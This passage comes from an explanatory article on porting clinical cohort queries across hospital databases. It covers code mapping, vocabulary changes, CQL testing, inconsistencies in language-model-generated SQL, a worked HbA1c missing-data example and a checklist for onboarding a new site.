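These results support careful mapping, but they cover only part of what moving a query involves. Hripcsak and colleagues tested code sets in a single hospital's records, without any rules on dates or counts. The ICD-9 list in the first row of the table missed only 1.2% of patients because the database held about 30 years of ICD-9 codes and only a few years of ICD-10 codes. At an American hospital whose records begin in 2016, the same list would find almost nobody. If the records began in 2012, it would find a plausible number of patients but probably miss much more than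 1.2%.

Converting a query from one coding system to another often requires judgement. According to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, more than 90% of the entries in a 2009 table for converting American ICD-10 codes to ICD-9 were only approximate. In Britain, *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tested whether one SNOMED code and its descendants could replace a list of Read codes, an older British system. This was possible for 257 of 276 diseases. Of those 257, the new codes selected exactly the same patients for 29 and had an F1 above 0.9 for 135, so nearly half fell short of that level.

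A mapping that covers more codes may also merge more of them. *Lost in transformation* examined how 585 kidney-related ICD codes mapped to other systems. Phecodes, which group diagnoses for genetic research, covered 95% of the codes, but 14 of the 87 groups combined at least ten codes each. The SNOMED mapping usually matched codes one to one but covered only 35%. Coverage was far higher at Columbia, probably because the two studies used different mapping tables. A researcher should therefore ask which table a site used, not just whether it has "mapped to SNOMED".

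The codes behind an OMOP query can also change over time. Dymshyts (2024) compared vocabulary releases and found changes affecting 343 of the 599 cohort definitions in OHDSI's library. In the definitions' code sets, 630 codes had become non-standard and 854 source codes had dropped out. Another 114 codes had changed domain, mostly from conditions to observations, so a query that searched only the condition table would no longer find them. Two hospitals with different vocabulary releases can therefore run identical SQL and search for different diagnoses. Dymshyts counted codes and definitions rather than patients, so the effect on cohort size is unclear.

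### Running the same definition on different platforms

SQL written for OMOP won't run on a database with different tables, but that failure is at least visible. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a standard for writing the logic of a definition once, so that a separate program can translate it for each platform. *Toward cross‐platform electronic health record‐driven phenotyping using Clinical Quality Language* (Brandt, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) tested CQL with an existing definition of heart failure that combined age, diagnoses, visit types and echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart).

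The program first ran on OMOP databases at two American medical centres. It selected 668 of 8,657 patients (7.7%) at Northwestern and 20,486 of about 1.8 million (1.1%) at Weill Cornell. At each centre, a reviewer checked 25 selected patients and 25 others who had a heart failure code and an echocardiogram but had not qualified. The program had applied the rules correctly to all 100.

They then ran the definition on 1,000 simulated patients, once in OMOP and once in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. Both versions selected the same 94 people.

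This is good evidence that the translation preserved the logic. It doesn't show that the definition finds heart failure equally well everywhere, and Brandt and colleagues describe the review as a technical check, not a clinical validation. The FHIR data were a converted copy of the OMOP data, so the test included none of the differences between real hospitals. The review covered only 50 unselected patients, so it could have missed an error affecting up to about 6% of such patients.

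Each platform also needs its own translation program, and theirs did not yet support every CQL operation. Some institutions had spent considerable time on earlier systems for running shared logic and still failed to get them working.

### What generated queries add

A model may build one database's peculiarities into a query without mentioning them. For example, it may search for words instead of codes, as Yan and colleagues and the CLINSQL study both observed. A query that looks for tests named "HbA1c" will miss results from a hospital that calls the test "glycated haemoglobin". *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* notes that abbreviations and terms vary between sites, between clinicians and over time. If a hospital uses both names, the query will return only some of its results, with no sign that others are missing.

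An assumed table name causes a silent failure only if the table exists but holds different data than expected. A table called `medications` might contain prescriptions at one hospital and pharmacy dispensing records at another, and the metformin study's index date depends on dispensing.

A valid code can also match no records at a particular site. LOINC has more than one code for HbA1c, and a hospital may use only one of them. The others will still pass the vocabulary lookup, so the only way to catch the problem is to count the hospital's records for each code.

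Asking the model to write a new query for each database can solve these problems but may introduce others. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande tested this in *Same Data, Different Schemas* (May 2026). For each of two invented businesses, a social-media service and a shop, they stored the same data in ten table layouts and had four models write queries for each layout to answer the same 15 questions. Each question should therefore have had the same answer in every layout.

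| Model family | Average agreement, social media | Average agreement, shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The shop test used clearer questions and some newer models, including GPT-5.4, so the improvement has more than one possible cause. The scores mix visible and silent errors because they count a query that failed to run as a disagreement with one that succeeded. They could also miss errors when two wrong queries agree. Stronger models released since then might be more consistent.

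Many of the errors were silent. Some queries ran and returned only zeros, blank values or no rows at all, often because the model had guessed how the database stored a value. For example, a query might search for "clip" when the database stored "Clip". Similarly, an exclusion for "type 1 diabetes" could exclude nobody if a hospital's database stored the name with capital letters.

Other results were plausible but wrong. One question was how often viewers had watched each creator's content. In one layout, the model took its list of creators from a table of streamers, who are only one kind of creator, and returned 1,480 rows instead of the correct 2,843. A cohort query would have the same error if it looked for patients with diabetes only among those in the table of hospital stays.

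For the shop data, Kanchinadam and colleagues also gave the models a description of what the data represented and how each layout stored it. Agreement improved, but about 10% of comparisons still disagreed. In the social-media test, DeepSeek wrote a correct query for one layout and an incorrect query for another, although the relevant tables had the same structure in both.

### One fixed query or a new one at each site

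A researcher can send the same query everywhere or have a model write one at each site from the same intent statement.

| | Fixed query | New query at each site |
|---|---|---|
| What stays constant | Codes, dates, thresholds and logic | The written intent |
| What can still differ | Records, conversion, vocabulary release | All of these, plus the codes and logic |
| What the site needs | A common layout, or a program that translates the query | An accurate description of its own tables |
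| What to check again | Whether the codes, units and kinds of record occur there, and how well the query finds true cases | The same things, plus every code and rule in the new query |

None of these studies compared the two strategies with language models at real hospitals. The closest evidence is the eMERGE experiment, in which people wrote the separate queries. *Facilitating phenotype transfer using a common data model* (2019) reports that the experiment's shared query exposed differences between the sites' own versions, even though every site had started from the same definitions, code lists, flow charts and pseudo-code. A model would probably introduce similar variation, and Kanchinadam and colleagues' results suggest that it might even when the data are fully equivalent.

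Running the same query at every site makes differences between sites easier to interpret. If the query returns twice as many patients per thousand at Hospital A as at Hospital B, the researcher can look for a cause in the patients, the records or the conversion. If a model generated a separate query for each hospital, the cause could also be a difference between the queries, such as `>` in one and `>=` in the other.

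A mistake in a fixed query goes to every site, so agreement between sites is no evidence that the logic is right. Fixed queries also require converted data. Conversion took the eMERGE sites 4 to 12 months, and Hripcsak estimates that a site would need to run about 10 to 20 definitions to justify the effort. A hospital that wants to join one small study might reasonably prefer a new query.

For a study across several sites, the best approach is probably a fixed query with a separate, short list of settings for each site's test names, units and table names. A model could draft the list for someone at the site to review. The dates, thresholds and exclusions would stay in the shared query, where local edits could not change them. CQL already allows definitions with adjustable settings of this kind.

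A site can still check the fixed query against a newly generated one if it runs both on the same records. Running each query at a different hospital would not work, because the records would differ too.

### A laboratory rule that removes patients

Suppose the researcher adds a rule to the metformin study requiring an HbA1c of at least 6.5% in the 90 days before the index date. Hospital A records nearly all its patients' HbA1c results. Hospital B sends most outpatient blood tests to an outside laboratory, which returns the results as scanned letters. In this invented example, each hospital has 1,000 patients who meet every other rule.

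| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every other rule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HbA1c of 6.5% or more (selected) | 760 | 240 |
| HbA1c below 6.5% | 190 | 60 |
| No result in the database | 50 | 700 |

The query joins each patient to their laboratory results and keeps those with a high enough value. It therefore excludes patients with no result along with those whose results are too low. At Hospital B it returns 240 people, all of whom meet the written criteria, and a researcher who saw only that number might assume the hospital was smaller.

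Chart review of those 240 patients would find no errors. Counting patients after each rule would show that the HbA1c rule removed 760 people at Hospital B and 240 at Hospital A, a difference worth investigating. Counting "no result" separately from "below 6.5%" would show that missing results are the cause. Among patients with a result, 80% pass the rule at each hospital, so the threshold and unit are probably fine.

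Dropping the rule at Hospital B would be a poor fix because it would admit about 200 people with an HbA1c below 6.5%, if the untested patients resemble the tested ones. The study also needs each patient's starting HbA1c to measure the change over the first year, and 700 patients would not have one. The researcher can't just keep the 240 patients who meet the rule either, because people tested inside the hospital may be sicker than the rest. The researcher therefore has to get the outside laboratory's results or leave Hospital B out.

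Missing results have the opposite effect on an exclusion. If the query excluded people whose blood tests indicated severe kidney disease, anyone without a kidney test would stay in, and the group would look larger and more complete than it should.

### Steps at a new site

1. **Ask what the database leaves out.** Someone who works with the records should say whether they include hospital stays, outside laboratories and pharmacy dispensing, when each kind of record begins, and how long patients usually stay in the database.
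2. **Compare the expanded codes.** Run the code sets against the site's vocabulary release and compare the result with the list saved at the first site. Review every code that has appeared, vanished or changed domain.
3. **Count how often the site uses them.** For each code set, count the records by code and year. For each laboratory test, also count the units and the blank values. A common test with no records needs an explanation before anyone runs the full query.
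4. **Write down the local settings.** Keep them separate from the shared query, and treat any change to a date, threshold or exclusion as a change to the intent statement.
5. **Run the invented patients again.** Load them in the site's own table layout and database software. One eMERGE site's software used a different power function from the others, so even a correct formula can behave differently after a move.
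6. **Count patients at each rule.** Separate those who fail a rule from those who have no relevant record, and compare the proportions with the first site's.
7. **Measure the error again.** Repeat the population summaries that Rao and colleagues describe, and review charts from both inside and outside the new cohort. A PPV from the first site is only a starting expectation.
8. **Decide whether the site can take part.** Make that decision before seeing the study's main result, and report any site that the study excluded or any rule that it changed there.
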